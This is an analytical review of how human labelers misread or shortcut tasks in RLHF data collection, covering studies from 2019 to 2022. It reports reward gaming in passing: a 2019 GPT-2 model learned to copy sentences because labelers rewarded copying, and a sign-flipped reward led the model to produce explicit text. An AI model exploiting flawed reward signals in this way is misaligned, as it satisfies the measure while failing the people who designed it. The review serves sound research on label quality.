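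The repeated pairs cannot catch labelers who misread the task consistently, and FARPLS shows praise for careful labeling even to someone who always judges by speed alone. Lyu and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with and did not train a reward model. The charts may also influence what labelers value. FARPLS highlights whichever feature is most unusual, so labelers may start to consider power use even if the researchers don't care about it. If researchers instead displayed the features that define the goal, the same charts could remind labelers of that goal.

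### Warning labelers about likely mistakes

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have studied labeler mistakes on a task with correct answers. In Project Sidewalk, volunteers look through street images and mark obstacles and other features that matter to people with disabilities. A common mistake is to mark a driveway as a curb ramp, the slope that lets a wheelchair user get from the sidewalk to the street. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a program that predicts such mistakes and warns the labeler immediately.

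The team first wrote rules based on city planning and on how volunteers behave. One rule treats a curb ramp label in a residential area as probably wrong if it is far from any intersection. Another treats a label as more reliable if the volunteer zoomed in before placing it. They used the rules to make rough judgments of about 196,000 existing labels and trained a neural network on those judgments. They then refined the network for each city with 200 labels that experts had checked.

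When the network predicts a mistake, a window shows a tip, such as a reminder not to label driveways as curb ramps. The labeler can keep the label, remove it or look at common mistakes. The warning comes after the labeler has decided, so it is less likely to replace the labeler's judgment.

Li and colleagues tested the system with 34 people, 17 of them with warnings. By their measure, warnings raised precision, the share of labels that were correct, by 19.2 percent. The gain was significant overall and for present and missing curb ramps. The counts for all labels show where it came from:

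| Type of label | Wrong labels, no warnings | Wrong labels, warnings | Share correct, no warnings | Share correct, warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curb ramp | 487 | 23 | 47% | 95% |
| Missing curb ramp | 61 | 29 | 81% | 89% |
| Obstacle | 124 | 77 | 71% | 79% |
| Surface problem | 55 | 26 | 82% | 91% |
| Missing sidewalk | 17 | 10 | 85% | 88% |
| All | 744 | 165 | 64% | 89% |

Curb ramps account for 80 percent of the difference in wrong labels. The paper does not report how many of the 487 were driveways, but the pattern fits a shared misreading much better than scattered carelessness. One participant who received warnings had been labeling driveways and realized the mistake midway, after opening the page of common mistakes. A program prompted the sort of correction that people expect from an in-person session.

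The groups with and without warnings both attended live video sessions in which moderators gave a short introduction and answered questions privately. Everyone also completed a tutorial of about five minutes and saw illustrated examples at the start of each route. Even so, more than half of the curb ramp labels in the group without warnings were wrong. People who thought that driveways counted as curb ramps presumably saw no reason to ask.

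Warnings about curb ramps were right 88 percent of the time, but those about obstacles and surface problems were right only 36 and 38 percent of the time. (The paper's discussion section gives the last two figures as rates of false warnings, which contradicts its results section.) Participants overruled most warnings about obstacles and surface problems. The warnings seem to have improved performance on the task without teaching much beyond it, since both groups' quiz scores improved by about the same amount.

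A warning system can miss a misunderstanding that its designers did not anticipate. Volunteers in Chicago often marked a ramp as missing when it only lacked the textured strip that warns blind pedestrians, and the network's predictions for that type of label were poor in that city. In reinforcement learning, the clips also change as the agent learns, so a network trained to recognize mistakes on early clips may miss them on later ones.

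Both experiments measured what an interface adds after a live briefing, so it is unknown how well labelers would do with the interface alone. In the FARPLS experiment, a host explained the robot, the task and the interface to all participants and made sure they understood. Some participants suggested that written descriptions of the features could replace the host's spoken ones.

### Small samples and the influence of being watched

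With 17 people in each group, Li and colleagues planned to detect differences of about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. Because the difference in time was not significant, they conclude that the warnings did not slow people down. But the group with warnings took 22 percent longer on average, and the times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real delay. Basu and colleagues' 74 percent is less certain than it would be with a hundred independent choices, because only ten people made the choices.

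An experimenter can also change people's answers, because they may try harder when someone is watching or adopt the experimenter's opinion instead of giving their own. Software can also make people feel watched. Eight of the 17 people who received warnings felt that an AI was observing them, and none in the other group did. Li and colleagues suspect that this feeling explains part of the improvement. Their moderators followed a script, which keeps instruction equal across groups but leaves less room to respond to one person's confusion.

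### What live sessions cost

Li and colleagues paid each participant $45 to $60, at $30 an hour for a session of 90 to 120 minutes. That is more than the $36 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for all 5,000 labels for an Atari game. Two moderators spent a combined 18 to 24 hours running the six sessions.

The FARPLS participants made 4,830 judgments, almost as many as one of those Atari games required. They spent about 19 hours labeling, but their sessions took between 63 and 84 hours in total, including instruction, loading times, questionnaires and interviews. A live briefing is expensive for someone who will answer 40 questions, but adds little to the cost of each label for a contractor who will answer thousands.

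### In person or remote

None of these experiments compared in-person labelers with remote ones. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no such comparison for RLHF and looked to research on online surveys, which found mixed evidence on whether distractions at home reduce data quality. However, that research concerns attention rather than whether people understand the task.

A useful comparison would use a task with a fixed goal, such as the robot that must stay upright, and give everyone the same written instructions. Researchers would count mistakes separately on pairs where a likely misreading leads to the wrong choice. They would also need a group with a silent experimenter in the room, to separate the effect of correcting people from the effect of watching them.

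## Summaries labeled through a vendor in 2019: a model that learned to copy

In 2019 OpenAI researchers wanted to train a language model on human judgments of text. They bought the judgments from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, whose freelancers learned the task from Scale rather than in person from the researchers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe what went wrong in unusual detail.

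The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, very small by current standards. In two of the four tasks, it continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each question, a labeler chose the best of four outputs. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

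Five thousand labels were enough for each style task. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 percent of comparisons for happiness and 86 percent for description. The main summarization models used 60,000 labels each and learned mostly to copy.

### From the researchers to the freelancers

The written instructions for Reddit summaries were a few lines long. A good summary is useful and "a good summary in general", states the important points accurately, and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information not in the text. For news, the researchers added that a summary is bad if it contains quotations not found word for word in the article. They also sent Scale about 100 example comparisons that they had answered themselves.

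Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, who then answered many questions about the untrained model's outputs. When nearly all the labelers chose the same option, Scale kept the question as a benchmark item, with that option as the correct answer. Scale then hid these items among the real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

If trusted labelers all misread the task in the same way, they would still agree with each other, so this procedure could test freelancers against those wrong answers and fail the ones who judged as the researchers did. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) reports that workers relabeled a small sample of the researchers' own comparisons every day, and that the system raised an alert if quality fell too low. This gave some protection, but it could only detect misunderstandings that affected the comparisons in the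 sample.

Scale normally sent each task to several people and held back finished batches until it knew more about the people who had labeled them. OpenAI wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, so Scale returned each label after only one person had done the task.

### What the model learned

The trained model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper. The next table lists these shares beside the results of the researchers' own accuracy check, in which they read 30 summaries of each kind.

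| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Model trained on labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Model trained on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Model trained on both | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

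Labelers preferred summaries from the copying model, which was trained with 60,000 labels, to human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on news. But they chose the model's summaries only 45 percent of the time on Reddit and 40 percent on news when the alternative was the first three sentences of the text, which a very simple program can extract.

Copying could become common even though it started out rare, because training amplifies small differences in reward. For Reddit, the researchers set the penalty for straying from the original model to 0.03 and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over that model's outputs. If copied summaries earned a tenth of a standard deviation more than others, training that reached the optimum would multiply their odds by exp(0.1/0.03), or about 28. A model that originally copied in one summary out of 25 would then copy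 in more than half.

### Gap in the instructions, misreading or haste

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The untrained model copied occasionally, the copied sentences were usually true, and labelers rewarded them. This requires no mistake by any labeler. The instructions penalized false information and did not mention copying, so the fault lies in a gap in the instructions. (The paper's main text adds that labelers had instructions to penalize redundancy, but the instructions printed in its appendix contain no such rule.)

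The accuracy figures make this explanation plausible. If each of the untrained model's summaries has a 20% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, about 80% of sets of four contain at most one accurate summary. A conscientious labeler who applied the rule about false information would often have chosen the copied summary.

However, the gap does not explain why labelers also rejected summaries written by people, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The other explanation is that labelers were saving time, since checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it" and attributed it to labelers' wish to work as fast as possible. A labeler who takes this shortcut may still know what a good summary is.

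Misreading the task could have had the same effect. Some labelers may have believed that a summary should use the author's own words, or that rewording counts as adding information. The rule about quotations in the news instructions could have encouraged this misreading, because a labeler might apply it to any phrase that resembled the article.

Later work suggests that the explanation differs between news and Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers with far more thorough training also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined the 20 of 143 comparisons where that preference was strongest. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, probably because the "summaries" were highlights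 from news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. Much of the 84 percent on news in 2019 may therefore not have been labeler error.

In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time. Simple copying from Reddit posts did poorly with the better-trained labelers in the 2020 study, so misreading or haste seems most likely in the 2019 Reddit comparisons. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the 2020 study used only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The 2019 model's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long, and some of their advantage over human-written ones may have come from covering more of the post.

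The 2019 labels don't show why labelers chose copied summaries, because they would look the same whether labelers were following incomplete instructions, misreading them or hurrying. One possible clue is that the trained model seldom copied useless openings. It began with the first three words of the text in 28 percent of Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2 percent when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". If labelers had checked only for copying, they would have had no reason to mark down a copied greeting. But the untrained model also skipped greetings, so Ziegler and colleagues could not establish that the reward model had learned to reward anything besides copying.

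Common consistency checks would not have helped either. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest changing the order of the options to catch people who settle for the first acceptable answer, but labelers who preferred copied summaries would have chosen them in any position. It would have been more useful to record the time spent on each question, ask labelers to explain their choices, or give a second group instructions that included a sentence about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of four. They wanted to make disagreements easier to handle, but the answers could also have revealed that labelers misunderstood the task, for example if they had written "not in the post" beside accurate paraphrases.

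### Who agreed with whom

After collecting the data, two of the researchers answered 100 questions on sentiment and 100 on Reddit summaries that five labelers had also answered. Each question had four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time.

| Agreement between | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
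| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |

The paper's main text gives 38 percent for sentiment and 46 percent for summaries as the rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, but the table gives these as the rates between two labelers. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's version in their survey. That version suggests that labelers agreed with researchers more on summaries than on sentiment, while the table shows the reverse.

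The table also contains a hint about the kind of error. Suppose each person finds the best option with some probability s and otherwise picks at random. Two people then agree with probability

0.25 + 0.75 × s₁ × s₂

The rate of agreement within each group, researchers or labelers, gives a value of s for that group, and the product of the two values predicts how often a researcher and a labeler should agree. For sentiment, the prediction is 47 percent and the actual figure is 44, so the labelers seem to judge as the researchers do, but with more noise. For summaries, the prediction is 52 percent and the actual figure is 38, a gap of more than two standard errors, so the labelers had something in common that the researchers did not share.

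This could be a misreading or a shortcut, since either would lead labelers to similar choices. It could also partly reflect the tastes of the two researchers. All 100 questions in the agreement check showed outputs of the untrained model, which rarely copied, so the check covered few of the choices between copying and rewording that later shaped the model.

### Why nobody caught it during training

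The researchers collected labels "online", or during training. The program continually sent labelers the current model's outputs and refitted the reward model 19 times per run. For summaries, this worked better than "offline" collection, in which labelers saw only the untrained model's outputs. Labelers preferred the online model about 65 percent of the time, and the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

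But the speed left little time for checking. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have changed the reward. The researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended.

The benchmark items also became less useful as training went on. They all came from the untrained model, so freelancers could tell them apart from real questions more and more easily. They also tested the wrong skill, because few of them can have contained a copied summary. Meanwhile, the real questions offered fewer and fewer alternatives to copying. Once a model copies 98 percent of its sentences, a labeler who dislikes copying will usually have only copied summaries to choose from.

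Scale AI did catch a similar shortcut on the description task. The most vivid continuation was usually the longest, and some labelers evidently began to pick the longest option without reading closely. Scale AI noticed because an audit found lower quality and the average time per task was falling. It then added benchmark items in which the longest option was wrong. Scale AI could not have used this remedy against copied summaries, because it depends on knowing the right answer and nothing in the instructions made copying wrong.

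Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should have collected labels in batches. Labelers would judge a large set of outputs, and the researchers would then fit the reward model and keep it fixed while training the language model. Labelers would then judge a new set of outputs from the trained model. Batches give researchers days instead of minutes for quality control and let them read the labels before they affect training. OpenAI used batches in its next study of summaries and also worked much more closely with labelers.

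### Evaluation by the same labelers

The researchers measured success by asking Scale's labelers, under the same instructions, which summaries they preferred. If labelers reward copying during both training and evaluation, the model scores well because it learned their mistake. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". It can show that the model satisfies its labelers, but not that they judged what the researchers cared about.

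In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah praised the use of human evaluation, which seemed to him significantly more robust than any automated system. In this case, though, an automated measure that did not depend on Scale's labelers was a useful warning sign. ROUGE is a crude measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The model trained on labels scored lower on ROUGE than the model trained on human-written summaries, for both Reddit and news, yet labelers preferred it 97 percent of the time for Reddit and 80 percent for news.

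The researchers also labeled outputs themselves throughout the project, since they knew they were trying to do the task honestly. They were uneasy about publishing judgments of their own model, so they published only those from the accuracy check.

Shortcuts in the labels remain a problem. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a recent dataset of human preferences between descriptions of emotions. The dataset began with pairs on which three labelers had all agreed. After removing the influence of writing style, the study found almost nothing left in the labels for a model to learn. Testing a model against more labels of the same kind would reward it for style alone.

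### Letting labelers stop a run

While researchers were training a model to continue text in a happy tone, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever labelers would rate lowest. Such an error normally leads to gibberish, but this one also reversed the penalty for diverging from the original model, and with both reversed, the text stayed fluent. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it ended.

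Ziegler and colleagues proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on an assembly line can pull to halt production. Labelers see a model's outputs before anyone else, and most would have recognized page after page of explicit text as a malfunction. The cord would have helped less with copying, because labelers who thought copied summaries were good had no reason to pull it. Those who wondered whether the researchers wanted copied sentences would have needed a way to ask, but Scale's system sent OpenAI only the number of the chosen option for each question.

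## Summaries again in 2020: training, a shared chat room and calls

In OpenAI's next study of summaries, labelers could ask the researchers what they wanted. Stiennon and colleagues attributed the problems in 2019 to labelers judging quality differently from how the researchers had intended. They therefore collected comparisons in large batches instead of while the model was training, and they trained and supervised the labelers themselves rather than leaving this to a vendor.

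The researchers said they wanted a model to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible in their own opinion, and they hired labelers only because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. A labeler who consistently preferred another kind of summary was therefore mistaken about the task, even if many readers would have shared that preference.

### How labelers learned the task

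The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. In a related task, labelers scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For this task, the researchers collected the first few labelers' questions and gave later labelers a list of answers.

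The instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness, and matching its style. Labelers also got a glossary of Reddit slang and an example of a labeled comparison. The list resembles the ranked tiebreakers for the 2017 robots, but the researchers told labelers that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn how through practice and feedback. The excerpt in the paper doesn't mention copying, so labelers may have had to learn the researchers' view of it from examples.

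Even trained labelers could disagree about how to weigh these qualities. In one post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. The other accurately described her as expecting to cry and offend her mother-in-law, but left out the dress shopping. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The ranking puts essence above accuracy and so favors the first, but the three who chose the second did not necessarily misread anything.

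New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The explanation helps because a labeler who learns only that an answer was wrong cannot tell whether they overlooked a fact in the post or gave too much weight to style. The researchers kept labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' own choices. Labelers were paid by the hour regardless of output, which gave them less reason to hurry.

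Once the real work began, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a pool that others also answered. The researchers used these shared questions to compare labelers, and showed the labelers cases of disagreement. The researchers also sometimes answered questions themselves and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask for clarification and discuss difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room, and they could attend office hours. Occasionally a researcher and a labeler discussed their disagreements on a video call. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

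The labeling website also let labelers explain a choice or raise a concern, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had received only the number of the chosen option. The researchers relied on these explanations when they checked the labelers' preference for the opening sentences of news articles.

### Reading the summary before the post

On the website, labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote a "naive interpretation" of each, a note of what it seemed to mean. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

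The order matters because a summary is for people who have not read the original. Someone who reads only that the writer expects to offend her mother-in-law will wonder what the occasion is, while someone who already knows about the wedding dress will fill that gap without noticing. Stiennon and colleagues found that the notes revealed ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed, but they did not measure how many choices this changed. The exercise mainly prevents mistakes about the summary, not about the goal, although it also puts labelers in the position of the summary's intended reader.

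### Checking for drift

Labelers who understand a task at first may gradually change their criteria. To detect this "labeler drift", the researchers included in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a supervised model trained to imitate them. A change in how often labelers preferred the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

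This check can only detect change, so labelers who consistently misread the task from the start would still produce a stable rate. Two changes can also cancel out, for example if labelers become stricter about both accuracy and clarity, and one kind of summary is more accurate while the other is clearer. The supervised model also went through several versions, so the comparison was not completely fixed.

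*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gives some reason to keep checking labelers' work. Three people labeled tweets in batches, and their chance-corrected agreement was 33 points higher on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other than on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. In later batches, two of the three increasingly gave the same answer many times in a row, which suggests habit rather than judgment. These are correlations, and people who label at the same time may share a mood as well as an understanding of the task. Still, a single test at the start would have missed the decline.

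### Agreement in 2019 and 2020

The researchers had labeled the most comparisons for summaries by a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. On these, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (± 2), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (± 4). The difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other.

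Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time. The rate ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest.

These figures look far better than the 38 percent for Reddit summaries in 2019, but labelers then chose among four summaries, so guessing produced 25 percent agreement instead of 50. A standard correction puts both on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

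corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Agreement between | Observed, 2019 | Corrected, 2019 | Observed, 2020 | Corrected, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that the two sets of questions were about equally hard. Agreement between researchers and labelers tripled, and sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain that. In 2019 the labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a misreading or a shortcut. In 2020 the reverse was true.

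The comparison is still not a clean one:

- The correction assumes that an unsure person guesses among all the options. With four summaries, people often rule out two and hesitate between the others, so a corrected score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing for two options as for four.
- In 2020 the researchers left out comparisons where either person had no preference. This removes some of the hardest cases and raises agreement.
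- The summaries came from different models, and the 2020 posts had passed stricter filters.
- The 77 percent comes from one subset. The 73 percent for all the training data corresponds to 0.46, still far above 0.17.
- The 2020 labelers had already passed a test of agreement with the researchers. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing people who already judged as the researchers did, rather than from teaching anyone.

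When researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 percent otherwise. People who have discussed a question no longer give independent answers, so the 95 percent might reflect one researcher persuading another or giving way. *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, includes a similar case. Twelve people learning to label the messages matched the reference labels 65 percent of the time at first, and 92 percent after seeing the reference and revising their answers. The paper warns that the second figure measures how readily they responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label new messages.

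### What kind of error remained

Taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Voting cannot correct a misreading that all the labelers share, so the errors it corrected must have been of another kind.

A rough calculation suggests that most were. If labelers make independent errors, and agree 72 percent of the time both with each other and with researchers, the majority of three should agree with a researcher about 78 percent of the time, which is close to the actual figure. However, the calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard, and voting would also suppress a misreading that only a few labelers had.

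Removing the labels of workers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so losing a few workers' labels should have lowered it only slightly. If those labels had biased the reward model, removing them should have noticeably improved it.

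This is encouraging, but the researchers had already dismissed the weakest labelers by then. They also tested the reward model against other labels from the same workforce, using only those given with enough confidence that they agreed with a researcher's about 80 percent of the time. If the whole workforce had misread the task in the same way, the error would have affected both the training labels and the test, and filtering would not have revealed it.

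More direct evidence shows that the labelers no longer liked copying more than the researchers did. Between two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the one with more copied text 58 percent of the time and researchers chose it 62 percent of the time (± 4).

The trained models did not learn to copy wholesale either. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the share was 49 percent before training on labels and 46 percent after. For the smaller model, it rose from 49 to 53 percent. Better labels cannot fully explain this, because these models had first learned from human-written summaries, and the 2019 model that started the same way had also copied little from Reddit.

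Labelers also evaluated the finished models, which had been a weakness of the 2019 study. They preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length. This time the researchers also checked the evaluations and agreed with labelers on 73 percent of them.

### Labeler hours and researcher time

Stiennon and colleagues describe their data collection as expensive compared with earlier work. The training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and significant researcher time, but they don't report the total cost in dollars or how many hours the researchers spent.

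The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. If labelers spent 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands" can mean, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for the video clips of 2017. At the minimum wage Christiano and colleagues used in their estimate, those hours would cost about $14,500.

Training probably accounted for a small part of this. The paper thanks 36 contractors by name, which works out to roughly 1,800 comparisons each. Even ten hours of instruction per person would come to 360 hours. The researchers' time may have been scarcer, since they had to write explanations, label comparisons, answer questions and hold calls.

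The researchers could not afford to test the alternative of having labelers spend the same time writing good summaries and training a model to imitate them, so it is unknown whether careful comparisons were the best use of the money.

### What the chat room contributed

The 2020 study does not provide enough evidence to answer this. From 2019 to 2020, the researchers changed the models, hiring, pay, instructions, training and timing of data collection, and added the chat room, office hours and calls. They do not report how many questions labelers asked or how often an answer changed a label.

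In a neighboring field, an experiment by Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, came closer to isolating it. Crowd workers read a short text and wrote one definitely correct sentence, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Thirty-seven people worked without expert help. Another 30 received new rules each week from linguists who had looked for weaknesses in the data. The remaining 32 received the rules and could also discuss the task with the linguists on Slack.

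The chat had no measurable effect on the resulting dataset. Workers' chance-corrected agreement on the labels was 0.64 with the rules alone and 0.63 with rules and chat. But the chat took the linguists eight to ten extra hours a week, nearly doubling their work. Counting the linguists' time at $40 an hour, Parrish and colleagues estimate that the rules raised the cost of each example by 31 percent, and the rules and chat together by 59 percent.

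The chat may have reduced misunderstanding. Most questions on Slack were about whether a certain strategy satisfied a rule, and in the last two of the five weeks, workers with the chat followed the optional rules correctly more often than those without it. However, they also attempted these rules less often and may have picked easier cases. The group without Slack could still email questions and received explanations that way, so the experiment compared chat with slower help rather than no help. The workers were also writing sentences, which is a different task from comparing them.

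Labelers in 2020 could also discuss comparisons with each other, and there is better evidence that this helps. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) randomly assigned crowd workers to work alone or in pairs on three tasks: telling Siberian huskies from malamutes, reading license plates, and transcribing speech. Those in pairs first answered alone, then chatted for two minutes and could change their answers. They made significantly fewer errors after the chat in all three tasks. Knowing that a partner was waiting made workers spend longer on the dog task, but it improved their initial answers only in transcription, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the conversation.

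Discussion also reduced errors that voting could not. When Ho and Yin combined many independent answers about the dogs, the majority was still wrong on about 20 percent of the images. This fell to about 10 percent when they combined answers given after discussion. But when the same workers then answered similar questions alone, they did no better than people who had not yet talked to anyone.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) studied a task that depended more on written rules. Workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Under the rules, a national official lives in the country, but a city official does not necessarily live in the city. All the workers had passed a quiz on the rules. In one condition, 38 workers debated their disagreements in a live chat. In the other, 12 workers read a single written argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy rose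 by 16.7 percentage points with the chat and by 6.8 with the written argument.

Chen and colleagues read the chats and attributed 18 percent of the changed answers to a worker learning something about the rules, and most of the others to an argument about the particular sentence. So conversation corrected some misunderstandings of the task even among people who had passed a quiz. On later questions that workers answered alone, accuracy was 73.9 percent after live chats and 66.7 percent without any argument, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

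The live debates took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for the written argument. At that rate, debating all 64,832 comparisons from 2020 would take more than 4,000 hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to collect more labels and accept the noise. That is reasonable if errors are random, but not if workers share a misreading. Their own system would not catch one either, because it pairs only workers who disagree.

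Feedback from someone who knows the intended answer seems more likely to have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, on judging the nutrition in meals, Ho and Yin found that workers later did better on their own only if they had received expert feedback and the new questions involved related concepts. They think the feedback, not the chat, caused the improvement. If that holds for summaries, the explanations during paid training may have helped labelers more than the chat room did.

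Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomized trial in which crowd workers wrote reading-comprehension questions, and found that expert feedback helped. One group completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with expert feedback and further selection after each round. On questions that people answered unanimously, human accuracy exceeded model accuracy by 13.9 points for this group and 7.0 points for workers without training, so the trained group's questions were harder for the model without confusing people. The gains were smaller when other workers gave the feedback instead of experts.

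The training took six to seven hours and cost about $120 for each worker who reached the final round, and experts spent about half an hour evaluating each worker. Only 20 percent of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round. As with the labelers of 2020, it is hard to tell how much of these workers' skill came from the training and how much they already had.

An answer in a chat room helps only the people who read it, but researchers can add it to the instructions so that it reaches more labelers. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) had workers look for examples that the instructions left unclear. The person who had commissioned the work decided some of these cases, and a program added the decisions to the instructions for the main task, which improved accuracy. This method needs no live conversation, and workers look for ambiguities instead of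 waiting until they feel confused.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had groups of workers debate the items on which earlier raters had disagreed most, then turned the results into new guidelines. The guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22 percent when people rated how similar two words were, and by 11 percent when they rated how toxic online comments were. Agreement of this kind shows that raters have settled on a common reading, but for a task with a fixed goal, a researcher would still have to check that this reading is the intended one.

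## Dialogue assistants since 2022: long guidelines, few instructions or separate rules

Guidelines are harder to write for an assistant that answers any request than for a model that only writes summaries. Users may ask for a cover letter, a poem, or help robbing a bank. Researchers can't describe a good answer to every request in advance, so they have to decide how much to tell labelers about good answers in general. In 2022, three companies published different solutions. OpenAI gave its labelers detailed instructions, Anthropic left most of the judgment to its workers, and DeepMind split the goal into short rules and had labelers judge answers against each rule separately.

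### Detailed instructions for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own judgments on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech.

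The contractors then went through onboarding, received written instructions for each task, and could ask questions in a chat room, as in the 2020 summary study. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to communicate closely with people who worked on the project full time. They revised the instructions as they went, partly because some passages proved confusing or inconsistent. Revisions prevent later mistakes, but labels given under the old wording stay in the dataset unless somebody removes or redoes them.

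Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each request. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a labeler who misread one request could get dozens of comparisons wrong. For most comparisons, the researchers saved money by using only one contractor, so no second labeler could catch a mistake.

The instructions also changed in a way that reversed some correct answers. Labelers had to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers "really care about". If a user asked for an insulting joke about a neighbor's nationality, an answer that supplied the joke would beat a refusal under the training priorities but lose to it under the evaluation priorities. The same team did both jobs, so a labeler who missed the change would have kept applying the training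 priorities during the evaluation, however carefully they worked.

The researchers chose these training priorities because teaching a model to refuse requires difficult decisions. A model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. But even where labelers understood their instructions perfectly, the reward model learned from labels that did not fully reflect what the researchers wanted. In most cases the trained model followed harmful requests, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

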